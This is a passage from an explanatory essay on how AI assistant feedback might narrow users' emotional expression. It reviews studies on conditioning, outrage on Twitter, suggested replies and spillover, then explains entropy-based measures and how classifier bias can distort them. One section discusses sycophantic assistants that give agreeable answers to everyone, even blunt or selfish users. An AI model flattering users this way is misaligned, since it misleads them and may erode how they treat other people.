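Later work suggests that the belief does not always matter. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had people talk about their emotions in an online chat with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, and both groups benefited similarly. This is consistent with the earlier result, since people can disclose different amounts and benefit equally, but it is a reason not to assume that a machine always has an advantage as a listener.

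Both experiments measured how people behave with an unfamiliar system. The freedom that Lucas and colleagues observed could fade if users learned over several months that sad messages brought a helpline number and a quick end to the conversation. It could also fade if users came to see the assistant as a channel to the company that stores their messages, because someone might then be judging them.

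The comparison with service work therefore holds best for employees whose company monitors their tone, and less well for people who fear upsetting a companion chatbot. For most other people, the only similar pressure is that the help they get may vary with the emotion they express. No trainer tells them which emotions get better help, so they would have to learn this from the replies.

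## How feedback changes the emotions people express

People can learn which emotions to show an assistant in two ways. One is reinforcement, in which they repeat expressions that got a good response and drop those that got a poor one. For example, someone who jokes in a meeting and hears silence might never joke there again. The other is norm learning, in which they copy what seems usual among the people around them, even if nobody has responded to them yet. A colleague who notices that nobody jokes in meetings might stay serious from the start.

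A simple rule describes reinforcement. After each response, people move their expectation part of the way towards what they actually got:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (response − old expectation)

Psychologists call the term in brackets the prediction error. Suppose a user expects a response worth 6 out of 10 when they mention feeling sad, because that is roughly what they get from friends. To this user, the assistant's responses are worth only 2. With a learning rate of 0.3, three sad messages have the following effect:

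| Sad message | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.00 | 2 | −4.00 | 4.80 |
| Second | 4.80 | 2 | −2.80 | 3.96 |
| Third | 3.96 | 2 | −1.96 | 3.37 |

If messages that leave out the sadness reliably get a response worth 3.5, a user who always chose the better option would stop mentioning sadness after the third message. Most of the learning happens early because the user's prediction errors shrink with each message. A user who has stopped can't discover that the assistant has improved, so if a later version gave responses worth 8 to sad messages, this user would still expect 3.37.

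People can learn different things from the same assistant, depending on the responses they already expect. For someone who expects little sympathy because their friends offer so little, a slightly more sympathetic response from the assistant is a pleasant surprise and raises their expectations.

People learn norms by copying examples, but users of an assistant rarely see what other people write to it. They may pick up norms from screenshots that others post, messages that an app suggests, or the assistant's own tone.

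### Small signs of approval

In the 1950s, psychologists began testing whether small signs of approval could change what people say, an effect they called verbal conditioning. *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (Maxwell, 1970) describes the main experiments. In 1955, Joel Greenspoon asked 75 students to say words in 50-minute sessions. Students said more plural nouns when he responded to those nouns with "mmm-hmm", and fewer when he responded with "huh-uh". But when either sound followed other words, students said more of those words.

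Charles Taffel had 90 psychiatric patients make up sentences, each starting with one of six pronouns. Saying "good" after sentences that began with "I" or "we" made patients use those pronouns more, but flashing a light bulb instead did not.

George Mandler and William Kaplan repeated Greenspoon's procedure and at first found almost no effect. They then asked participants what they thought "mmm-hmm" meant. Those who heard it as approval had said more plural nouns, while those who thought it meant they were going wrong had said fewer, so the two effects had largely cancelled out. An assistant's replies can be just as ambiguous. One sad user may think a helpline number shows concern, while another may think the assistant wants to end the conversation. An average over both users could show no change even if each had changed a lot.

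Other researchers conditioned statements of emotion rather than plural nouns. Salzinger (2008), in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, looks back on experiments that included a 1958 study with Stephanie Pisoni. In clinical interviews, responding selectively to statements of emotion could make people with and without schizophrenia produce more or fewer of them. People first changed how much they talked, then how much they talked about themselves, and only then how often they described their own feelings. If assistant users learn in the same order, someone who gets warm responses to happy messages may start by writing more about everything.

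In a later experiment, Stephanie Portnoy and Salzinger found that reinforcing positive statements of feeling was more likely to increase negative statements of feeling than neutral statements, and vice versa. People seem to have learned partly that expressing emotion in general was welcome. An assistant that rewarded joy might therefore draw out some sadness as well. One that discouraged sadness could also make people less willing to mention any feelings, though this is an extrapolation from the experiment.

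### Whether people have to notice the rule

Participants who guessed what the experimenter wanted may have been cooperating. Greenspoon interviewed the students afterwards and excluded ten who had noticed the connection between their words and the sounds. Critics thought such interviews were too short and vague to identify everyone who had noticed. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* used a more objective test of awareness with a version of Taffel's task, and found that only participants aware of the rule improved.

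Some evidence also supports unconscious learning. Paul Dixon and William Oakes gave participants a colour-naming task between trials, which made participants less able to report the rule but did not significantly reduce conditioning. Salzinger argues that the pronoun task was so obvious that people worked out a rule and enthusiastically followed it, whereas experiments with continuous speech showed conditioning without awareness.

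The original effect did not always replicate either. According to Maxwell, all seven published studies of plural nouns covered by a 1958 review had succeeded. In 1960, however, Joseph Matarazzo and colleagues failed to increase participants' use of plural nouns by saying "good", although the same word easily increased their use of words for people. In 1962, Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike reported another failure to replicate Greenspoon's result.

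If people learn from feedback only when they notice the rule behind it, users might learn from an assistant replying with a helpline number, but hardly from a slight drop in the accuracy of its answers. They would also need a reason to care about the rule. Students in a laboratory often want to help the experimenter, but someone asking an assistant for a recipe has no such wish to please it.

### Selective listening in therapy

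The psychologist Carl Rogers developed a therapy that was meant to be non-directive. The therapist listened warmly, and the client decided what to talk about. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* recounts how researchers soon used the "hm-hm" experiments to argue that Rogerian therapists were steering their clients too. In 1966, Charles Truax studied Rogers's own therapy and found that Rogers encouraged some kinds of statement more than others.

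A listener, such as an AI assistant, may favour certain statements without being told to, even while trying not to. But it is hard to show that a therapist's selective responses caused a client to change. Clients who talk with more insight after many sessions may have learned what pleases the therapist, or they may be getting better.

The article on conditioned stimuli also criticises the early experiments as somewhat naive, because researchers often decided in advance that a sound was a reward, regardless of who made it and who heard it. B. F. Skinner, whose theory inspired much of this work, called a response a reinforcer only if it made the behaviour more frequent. By that standard, a developer cannot assume that an assistant's sympathy rewards sadness, since it may lead some users to express sadness less often.

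To study therapists' responses, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used a language model to score 119,233 statements by 37 clients in 1,573 therapy sessions. The scores agreed fairly well with those of trained human raters. When therapists had just shown more empathy, clients expressed more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression, and less enjoyment. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in empathy went with an increase of 0.12 standard deviations in these negative emotions and a fall of 0.04 in enjoyment. The pattern was similar when therapists asked exploratory questions. Rapport in the previous session made no apparent difference to clients' openness or negative emotion.

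Therapists may show more empathy because a client is already upset, so these associations do not prove that empathy draws out sadness. If it does, sympathy and questions give people more opportunity to express sadness. Meta's chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions after training on heart reactions, which could reduce the sadness users express even if they don't learn to hold it back. This effect would probably disappear once the assistant started asking again, while a learned reluctance to mention sadness could last longer.

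### Likes and outrage on Twitter

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested both reinforcement and norm learning in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The Kavanaugh group was more politically engaged.

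The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to detect moral outrage. A tweet counted as outrage if it expressed anger, disgust or a similar feeling about a perceived moral violation, and included a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them. The researchers then tested whether the likes and shares a user received for outrage one day predicted how much outrage that user expressed the next day. They accounted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and the feedback their other tweets received.

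A doubling of feedback on outrage, for instance from five likes and shares to ten, predicted 2–3% more outrage from the user the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that small effects like this can add up over time and across a network. They might, but feedback can't keep doubling for long, since ten doublings would turn five likes and shares into 5,120. If feedback rises to ten and stays there, the learning rule predicts that the user will get used to it and their outrage will level off.

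Two other results fit that rule. Feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if most learning happens early. In both groups, users expressed more outrage after getting more approval than they had recently been getting. Users expressed less outrage after getting less approval than that only in the Kavanaugh group. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than their absence. An assistant almost always replies, so its users may find a cool response easier to notice than Twitter users find a missing like.

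The researchers also repeated the analysis for negative sentiment, which includes sadness and fear. In the Kavanaugh group, feedback had a smaller effect on negative sentiment than on outrage, and in the United group they found no effect. People who express outrage show others which side they are on, so approval from that side may be particularly rewarding. A user who tells an assistant about feeling lonely isn't taking a side, so the results for outrage may overstate how readily feedback would change the expression of other emotions.

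To study norms, Brady and colleagues estimated the political views of more than 27 million accounts that the users followed or that followed them. Users in more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers accounted for how extreme the users' own views were. Likes and shares also affected these users less, perhaps because they could already see how others behaved. The team used political extremity as a proxy for outrage in the networks because it could not measure outrage across so many accounts. People who are often outraged may also choose to follow more extreme accounts, so the network might be a result of their outrage as well as a cause.

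Two experiments, each with 120 people, addressed these problems. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. Half of them saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes than neutral ones, whichever network participants had seen. On their first choice, before receiving any likes, participants who had seen outrage mostly chose outrage, and those who had seen neutral tweets more often chose neutral ones. As the likes came in, both groups chose outrage more often. The odds rose by about 10% per choice among participants who had seen neutral tweets and by about 4% among those who had seen outrage.

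In the second experiment, likes matched the norm, so neutral tweets earned more of them in the neutral network. Participants there learned to post more neutral tweets somewhat faster than the others learned to post outrage. The same people could presumably have learned either. Feedback amplified outrage on Twitter because outrage attracted approval, and it would encourage calm in a setting that rewarded calm.

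These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter data, but participants chose between tweets that other people had written. They also knew that their task was to collect likes, whereas few people use an assistant to get the warmest possible reply. As in the pronoun studies, many participants may have spotted a rule and followed it.

Brady and colleagues also limit their conclusions to expression. They did not measure what people felt, and they suggest that social media might separate the outrage people post from the outrage they feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets. Readers thought the users had been more outraged than they reported. Users who copy the outrage they see may therefore be following a norm that exaggerates what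 others feel.

### Suggested replies

AI can also change what people express by writing some of it for them. Many messaging and email services suggest replies that a user can send with a single tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on how these suggestions affect emotion. Pairs of workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk chatted by text about how the site should handle unfairly rejected work.

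In the first experiment, 219 pairs of people exchanged messages, and the researchers randomly decided whether both people in each pair, just one or neither could use replies suggested by a Google system. Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages, and using more of them made the conversation more positive. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned 299 pairs to receive positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's standard suggestions or none. Conversations with positive or standard suggestions were more positive than those with negative suggestions or none, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35). Google's standard suggestions had about the same effect as those the researchers picked for being positive.

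Hohenstein and colleagues checked the result with a second text-analysis program, but the score they used counts positive and negative emotional words together. The check therefore shows that people used more emotional language with positive suggestions, but not whether that language was more positive. Negative suggestions, such as "I don't get it", reduced the amount of emotional language.

Part of the effect is adopted text, meaning words that the participants sent but did not write. Suppose the messages people type have an average sentiment of 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the suggested replies average 0.60. If 14.3% of messages are suggested, the overall average is

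(0.857 × 0.20) + (0.143 × 0.60) ≈ 0.26

A conversation can look more positive because people accept suggested replies, even if they type exactly as they did before. Comparing only the typed messages would help separate accepted suggestions from a change in how people write. Even then, typed messages could become warmer because people were answering a warmer partner. Testing whether people had learned to write differently would require later conversations without suggestions, but Hohenstein and colleagues observed each pair only once, for about six minutes on average in the second experiment.

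People could make a habit of using suggested phrases if those phrases get a better response. In the first experiment, when people used more suggestions, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. A person who sends the suggested reply "I like it" and gets a friendly answer might later type something similar unprompted. But participants gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using suggestions, whether or not those partners had used them, so people who worry about sounding like AI may avoid the stock cheerful phrases.

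In *Study uncovers social cost of using AI in conversations* (Fleischman, 2023), Hohenstein says that people who use AI to write text sacrifice some of their own voice. This is a reasonable concern for suggested replies sent with a tap, but it is less clear that people lose their voice when they go back to typing for themselves. Suggested replies can also have this effect on a person's voice without being trained on anyone's emotional reactions, if they are more positive than what the person would have written.

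### From the assistant to other people

A habit limited to conversations with an assistant would narrow only a small part of people's emotional lives. The effect would be much larger if the habit carried over into how people treat one another, as participants' tone towards ChatGPT seems to have done in the experiment by Bernays and colleagues.

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, recruited 1,261 people for two experiments. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with GPT-4 on a funny caption for a photo. Half knew their partner was an AI, and the others thought it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", by a supposed third participant called Taylor.

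Participants who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor's caption lower ratings in both experiments (d = 0.24). If ratings followed a bell curve, about 59% of this group would rate the caption below the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference was almost as large (d = 0.21) when participants thought Taylor would never see the rating, so politeness to Taylor doesn't fully explain it.

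People were also more demanding with an AI than with Alex, and they expressed less positive emotion and slightly more negative emotion, although they were no less polite. Tey and colleagues believe this demanding attitude affected the ratings. But the study had no group that worked alone, so it is also possible that working with Alex made people more generous than usual.

GPT-4 had slightly different instructions in the two conditions, to make it sound more like an AI or a person, but there is no sign that it rewarded people for being colder. Participants seem to have been colder because of what they believed about their partner. The experiment is good evidence that behaviour towards an AI can carry over for a few minutes, but not that an assistant's responses taught people to behave that way. It also measured how people judged a caption, not which emotions they expressed.

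Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, distinguish two ways that dealing with bots could affect how people later treat each other. People may copy a bot's bad behaviour, or they may become less empathetic after dealing with any bot, even a pleasant one. In their economic games with 4,171 participants, people who had played with uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans, and playing with bots in general reduced concern for others. If the second explanation is right, making an assistant respond equally well to every emotion would not fully prevent these effects.

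In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues drew on these and similar findings to propose that people get used to giving an AI short commands, without the politeness or give and take that other people expect, and then take those habits into human conversations. They call this "norm leakage" and expect flattering assistants to make it worse, because blunt or selfish users still get agreeable answers. In terms of the learning rule, such an assistant gives a high response to everything, so users have no reason to moderate what they say.

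An assistant that flatters everyone has no treatment gap, so it would pose a different problem. Gu and colleagues are mainly concerned with courtesy and patience, which could decline without any narrowing of emotional range. For instance, people might express more irritation with each other and just as much of every other emotion.

Gu and colleagues say they do not know how long these effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They add that the effects might be weak or reversed, since many people already write tersely in messaging apps, some may practise patience with an AI, and users may keep their habits with an assistant separate from those with close friends. They cite the four-week study that linked heavier chatbot use to less socialising as evidence that change can build up. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and people who were already withdrawing from others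 may have chosen to use the chatbot more.

In one study of creative work, people's ideas kept becoming more alike even after they stopped using AI. The study is a good model for testing whether emotional habits last, because it looks at what people produce without the tool. A similar test for emotion would need samples of what people write to friends, family and colleagues without AI help, both before they start using an assistant and many months later. That evidence is missing, and neither experiments that end minutes after a conversation nor messages partly written by AI can provide it.

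## Measuring the emotional range of a population

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, combines the two parts of emotional range, the number of emotions people express and the evenness of the mix, in a single number. A researcher sorts emotional messages into categories, works out the share p of each category, and calculates

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_k log₂ p_k)

Entropy is measured here in bits. If every message expresses the same emotion, the entropy is 0. Two equally common emotions give 1 bit, the same uncertainty as a coin toss, and four give 2 bits. The maximum for k emotions is log₂ k, so results based on different lists of emotions are not directly comparable.

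The entropy of a population has two parts:

population entropy = average entropy within each person + differences between people

To find the population entropy, a researcher averages everyone's shares for each emotion and applies the formula to the averages. Subtracting the average of the individual entropies gives a measure of how much people differ from each other, which is 0 if everyone expresses the same mix of emotions. The table shows three populations that express only joy and sadness.

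| Population | Population entropy | Within each person | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expresses half joy and half sadness | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half the people express only joy and half only sadness | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Everyone expresses 90% joy and 10% sadness | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The first two populations produce the same overall mix of messages, so a researcher who knew only the totals could not tell them apart. If the second population turned into the first, each person's range would widen while people became more alike. Ana and Ben, the two users in the opening section who came to express the same four emotions, changed in a similar way. Their combined entropy stayed at 2 bits, but the part within each person rose from 1 bit to 2 and the part between them fell from 1 bit to 0.

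The split between variety within people and differences between people is unreliable when each person writes only a few messages. Suppose everyone expresses joy and sadness equally often, but a researcher has only two messages from each person. By chance, half the people will express the same emotion in both messages, giving them an entropy of 0. The average within-person entropy will be 0.5 bits instead of 1, and the missing 0.5 bits will look like differences between people. With ten messages each, the average is about 0.92 bits. If users write less to an assistant over time, their ranges can appear to narrow even though nothing else has changed. Using the same number of messages from each person at both dates avoids this error.

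The choice of index can also affect whether emotional range appears to widen or narrow. A tutorial from QuantDev (2017) shows how to calculate Shannon entropy, Simpson's index and an index based on the Gini coefficient. One common form of Simpson's index is the chance that two randomly chosen messages express different emotions. Suppose someone who expressed joy and sadness equally now expresses 70% joy and 10% each of sadness, anger and fear. Their Shannon entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.36, but their Simpson's index falls from 0.50 to 0.48, because Shannon entropy gives more weight to rare emotions than Simpson's index does. In a case like this, researchers who choose an index after seeing the data could report either result.

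### Comparing situations and dates

Entropy does not show how closely expression tracks events, but a similar subtraction does:

dependence on the situation = overall entropy − average entropy within each situation

Information theorists call this dependence mutual information. Suppose a user has ten good days and ten bad ones and writes one message a day. If the user writes a cheerful message on every good day and a glum one on every bad day, the overall entropy is 1 bit, the entropy within each kind of day is 0, and the dependence is 1 bit. If the messages are cheerful on eight good days and two bad ones, the dependence falls to 0.28 bits. If they are cheerful on five of each, it is 0. The overall entropy is 1 bit in all three cases.

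This calculation requires a record of the user's situation from a source other than the message, such as a diary, exam results or the scores of the user's football team. If researchers inferred bad days from glum messages, expression would seem to fit the situation perfectly, and they would miss every bad day that users wrote about cheerfully.

To compare two dates, researchers can use Jensen–Shannon divergence:

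divergence = entropy of the average mix − average of the two entropies

The divergence is 0 if the mix of emotions is the same at both dates and 1 bit if the two dates have no emotions in common. In the opening section's example of a shift towards positive emotion, sadness and anger each fell from 30% to 20% of messages, while joy and gratitude each rose from 20% to 30%. The entropy is 1.97 bits at both dates, but the divergence is 0.03 bits, which shows that the mix has changed. To see the direction of the change, a researcher has to look at the shares.

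A substantial change can produce only a small divergence. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) used the measure to check whether 875 tweets they had chosen for labelling resembled their full collection of 2.7 million. Using the emotion classifier SpanEmo, they found a divergence of 0.059, which they considered extremely low. That may be close enough for a sample, but the divergence was only about 0.03 in the example above, where positive messages rose from 40% to 60%. Some software reports the square root instead, which would be 0.17 for the same change, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

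### Emodiversity and granularity

Psychologists have used entropy to measure the variety of emotions that individuals feel. *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem* (Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) applied a formula that ecologists use for the variety of species and called the result emodiversity. The paper used natural logarithms, so the maximum for 18 emotions is 2.89, which is equivalent to 4.17 bits.

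Quoidbach and colleagues' first study had 35,844 participants, recruited through a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated how often they felt each of nine positive and nine negative emotions, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "most of the time". People with higher emodiversity were less depressed, even after accounting for their average levels of positive and negative emotion. The effect was small, with emodiversity explaining about 1% of the variation in depression. In a second study of 1,273 Belgian adults, the researchers used health insurance records and found that higher emodiversity also went with fewer visits to the doctor.

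In 2017, Nicholas Brown and James Coyne criticised the use of Shannon entropy and the statistical analysis. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that their results were robust and replicable. Later studies of emodiversity and health have had mixed results.

The variety of emotions and their average level are hard to separate. Someone who rates guilt at 1 and the other eight negative emotions at 0 has a negative emodiversity of 0. To score higher, they would have to report another negative emotion, which would usually also raise their average. Yet in the French study, more negative emotion went with more depression, while a greater variety of negative emotions went with less. The result therefore depends heavily on how the analysis separates the two.

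This dispute is about whether emodiversity predicts health. Even if it doesn't, entropy can still describe a mix of emotions. A more important limitation for research on narrowing is that the participants reported what they felt, not what they expressed. Versyp, Ceulemans and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between momentary experienced and verbally expressed negative affect within interactions*, studied romantic partners during negative conversations. They found only inconsistent evidence that a person's negative feelings and negative words were related. One partner's negative words predicted the other partner's later feelings more consistently, although the effect was small. Researchers therefore can't substitute a survey of feelings for a study of messages, or the reverse.

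Emotional granularity is how precisely a person distinguishes their emotions. Someone with high granularity might feel ashamed on Monday and anxious on Tuesday, where someone else would just feel bad on both days. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate several emotions repeatedly and checking how closely the ratings move together. If a person's ratings of anger, sadness and fear always rise and fall together, their granularity is low. Such a person could still have the highest possible emodiversity if they gave every emotion the same rating, because their mix of emotions would be perfectly even.

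Emotional granularity in writing can also decline without affecting a measure based on broad categories. Suppose 20% of a user's messages express sadness, divided equally between disappointment, shame, grief and remorse. Later the user replaces all four with "I feel sad". The entropy among the sad messages falls from 2 bits to 0, so the entropy across all messages falls by 0.4 bits (20% of 2). A classifier with a single category for sadness would record no change. This loss seems plausible if an assistant gives the same sympathetic reply to every unhappy message, because the user gains nothing by being precise.

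### What existing studies cover

Most evidence on AI and the range of emotional expression concerns text that a model wrote or edited. Such text can be flatter than human writing even if people haven't changed how they write on their own.

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had language models rephrase tweets about climate change. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the rephrased versions were more neutral than the originals, whichever model and instructions the researchers used.

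Like suggested replies, an assistant's rephrasing can change the tone of a population's messages even if people type as before, so a researcher would need to separate the text people typed from the text they accepted.

More neutral wording also doesn't necessarily narrow the range of emotions expressed. If a model turns "I'm furious" into "I'm rather annoyed" and "I'm overjoyed" into "I'm pleased", the messages are milder, but they still express anger and joy in the same proportions. The range narrows only if some emotions disappear more often than others. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found signs of such an imbalance when four models continued or answered climate posts from Twitter and Reddit. The models softened negative emotions in particular, often making them neutral or even positive. The study examined text that users may read, so it doesn't show whether their own writing changes.

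Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review a wider body of research on language, perspectives and reasoning in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models' writing less varied, and that writing style has become more uniform on Reddit and in scientific papers. They also describe a study in which Indian participants who used a language model to write about subjects such as food wrote essays more like Americans' and referred less often to local rituals and symbols.

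These findings make it plausible that AI could narrow emotional expression too, but few of them measure emotion. Much of the text studied was also written with AI, including an unknown share of the Reddit posts. The evidence on voice assistants is closer to the question, because people speak to them in their own words. According to Sourati and colleagues, voice assistants have led people to soften their accents or speak in ways they consider more socially desirable. This shows that people can adapt their expression to a machine, but not that they express a narrower range of emotion. Sourati and colleagues also note a lack of long-term studies of how language models affect thinking.

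People and AI still express themselves differently when they talk to each other. In *The Cognitive–Affective Tradeoff In Human–AI Dialogue*, Deng and Tang (2026) analysed 5,000 conversations in which people used AI to help them keep a journal. The people's language was more emotionally expressive than the AI's and more focused on themselves. If users were copying the assistant's tone, the difference would probably be smaller. But this comparison doesn't show whether users' language changed over time, so they may have been even more expressive when they started.

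### Kim's comparison of human and model stories

*Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives* (Kim, 2026) compares stories people posted on an online relationship forum with 1,000 stories written by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Kim reports that the human stories covered an area of "expressive space" 1.70 times as large as the model's stories did.

Kim gave each story two scores from 0 to 10, one for narrative complexity and one for what the study calls affective intensity. Kim then plotted the stories as points in a square, with one score on each axis, and measured the area that a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose. The human area was 99.51 and the model's was 58.68. To make the comparison fair, Kim averaged the human area over random sets of 1,000 stories.

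The scores do not measure quite what their names suggest. In Kim (2026), in *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)*, which describes the data, the emotional score comes from VADER, a program that rates text by its positive and negative words. VADER's output runs from −1 for the most negative text to 1 for the most positive, and Kim converted it as follows:

emotional score = 5 × (VADER score + 1)

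An extremely negative story therefore scores 0, a neutral one 5 and an extremely positive one 10. The score measures how positive the wording is, not how intense. *A new study mapped 350,000 relationship stories* (Dolan, 2026) incorrectly describes it as the strength of emotional language, regardless of whether the feelings are positive or negative.

This also undermines the study's names for writing styles. Kim uses "collapse" for stories with intense emotion and very little narrative structure, and Dolan explains it as writers being too overwhelmed to organise their thoughts. But these stories averaged an emotional score of 9.95, so VADER rated their wording as almost as positive as possible. Many may have been short, cheerful posts. The stories in the "overstatement" group, which supposedly used many words to express little emotion, averaged 0.19, so their wording was extremely negative.

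The area could still show that the model's stories covered fewer combinations of tone and complexity, but the outermost points determine its boundary, so a few unusual stories can enlarge it considerably. The complexity score also depends partly on how often words such as "but" and "because" appear, so long stories tend to score higher. Kim limited the model to 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, while the human posts averaged 460 words and many were much longer. Some of the difference may therefore come from the length limit.

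Entropy gave the opposite result. Kim divided the square into 576 cells and calculated entropy from how evenly the stories filled them, which gave 5.103 for the model and 4.654 for people. The model's stories covered a smaller area but were spread more evenly within it. Neither result shows whether the model's emotional range was narrower, since a position in the square is not a kind of emotion. But because the two measures disagree, the 1.70 figure is a poor summary of how much narrower the model's writing was.

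Kim acknowledges that the comparison covers one model with one set of instructions and does not show that training on human feedback caused the difference. In Dolan's article, Kim calls it "a baseline result" and proposes a long-term study of whether repeated exposure to such models changes how people express emotion. The existing study did not examine users of an assistant, so the proposed one would address the question directly.

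Kim's *Robust to Which Measure?*, a later analysis of the same stories, found that the result depended on how emotion was measured. Averaging the emotion in a story's sentences lets positive and negative sentences cancel out, so a story that says "I adore him" and "he terrifies me" could come out as neutral. With a measure that allows this cancellation, the size of a story's emotional score had almost no relationship with its complexity (a correlation of −0.061). Two measures that kept the strength of each sentence gave weak positive correlations of 0.186 and 0.220. A study of assistant users that let emotions cancel out could also record mixed feelings as no feeling.

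### How classifier errors can look like narrowing

Researchers usually rely on classifiers because nobody can label millions of messages by hand. The first problem is choosing the categories. Ifländer and colleagues point out that most datasets use a few basic emotions from theories that assume people everywhere express emotion in similar ways, an assumption many psychologists dispute. The categories also merge frustration with anger and ignore whom or what an emotion is directed at. An assistant might discourage users' anger at itself without affecting their anger at a landlord, and a single anger category would mix the two.

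Whether a change counts as narrowing can depend on which theory of emotion is used. Dorn and colleagues had to fit more than 40 emotions from four theories into seven categories. One of the theories classifies disgust as a kind of anger, while others classify it as a separate emotion. If people replaced all their expressions of disgust with anger, the number of categories in use would decrease under a theory that separates the two but stay the same under the one that combines them.

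Classifiers can also be much less accurate for some groups than for others. Dorn and colleagues collected tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014, and estimated how many features of African American English each contained. Three African American annotators who spoke the dialect labelled the tweets that contained the most of these features, and the labels for the rest came from the full group of 12 annotators. The researchers then compared these labels with the output of several models.

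SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those with many features of African American English. GPT-4o-mini's rate of false anger detection was also more than twice as high for African American English, and it missed joy four times as often. The models' labels were more closely related to profanity than the African American annotators' labels were. A phrase such as "You're a fool" can be an insult, but among African American speakers it is often friendly teasing.

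The 60% figure depends partly on a low threshold. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at least 0.05, and a stricter threshold would probably produce fewer false alarms in both dialects. The labels are also uncertain, because two people labeled most of the tweets with many dialect features and only one person labeled each of the rest. But the four best-performing models all falsely detected anger at more than twice the rate in African American English than in the other dialect, so the problem is not specific to SpanEmo or its threshold.

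Such a bias could make emotional expression appear to narrow if people changed dialect when talking to an assistant. Suppose 10% of a user's messages are angry, and a classifier detects 80% of the angry ones. With SpanEmo's false-alarm rates, it would label 62% of the user's messages as angry if they were in African American English, but just over 30% if they were in General American English. If the user switched to General American English because the assistant understood it better, measured anger would fall by about half even though the user expressed just as much anger as before. Giving up one's dialect could be a serious loss of expression, but it is different from expressing less anger.

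Classifier errors can also hide narrowing. If everyone in a population expressed only joy, the true entropy would be 0 bits. But if the classifier mistook a tenth of the messages for sadness, the measured entropy would be 0.47 bits, the same as if a tenth of the messages had really expressed sadness.

Even a classifier that treats every group equally can become less accurate as people change how they write. Suppose 20% of messages express sadness at two dates a year apart. At first, people write things like "I feel really low", and the classifier detects 80% of the sad messages. A year later, more of them write "not sleeping well" or "it's been a long week", and it detects only 60%. With no false alarms, the results are:

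first date: 20% × 0.8 = 16%

second date: 20% × 0.6 = 12%

Measured sadness falls by a quarter because people word it differently, even though they express it as often as before. This error is a particular risk in studies of assistants, because users who get unwelcome replies to direct statements of sadness may become less direct before they stop mentioning it. The change in wording may still matter, since the models Peart and colleagues tested often responded less strongly to distress mentioned in passing.

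### Human labels, self-reports and repeated calibration

Researchers can correct this kind of error by having people label a random sample of messages and checking how often the classifier agrees with them. The correction is

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the sadness example, the false alarm rate is 0. Dividing 16% by 0.8 and 12% by 0.6 gives 20% at both dates. If the researchers labelled messages only at the first date and used that detection rate for both, they would get 15% at the second date and wrongly conclude that sadness had fallen, so they need to repeat the calibration at each date.

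A labelled sample of a thousand messages would include about 200 sad ones, enough to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within about 7 percentage points. The corrected share at the second date would then be between 18% and 23%, which is precise enough to reject the false figure of 15%. But groups with different error rates need separate samples, so the total number of labelled messages can grow quickly. A study that calibrated only on General American English would not correct false alarms in African American English.

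Human labels also contain errors. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, agreement across all annotators averaged 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the three African American annotators, agreement on anger was much higher, at 0.71. They also generally noticed more emotion than the other annotators, except for disgust in tweets with many dialect features. Choosing annotators who know the writers' dialect and culture is therefore likely to improve the labels, though three people cannot represent everyone who speaks the dialect.

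Annotators can also change their standards over time, especially if they know that researchers expect emotion to decline. Mixing messages from both dates and hiding when they were written would keep researchers from mistaking this for a change in the writers. Researchers should also keep the original messages so that they can run any new classifier on both sets. If they used a different classifier for each date, they could not tell a change in the messages from a change in the software.

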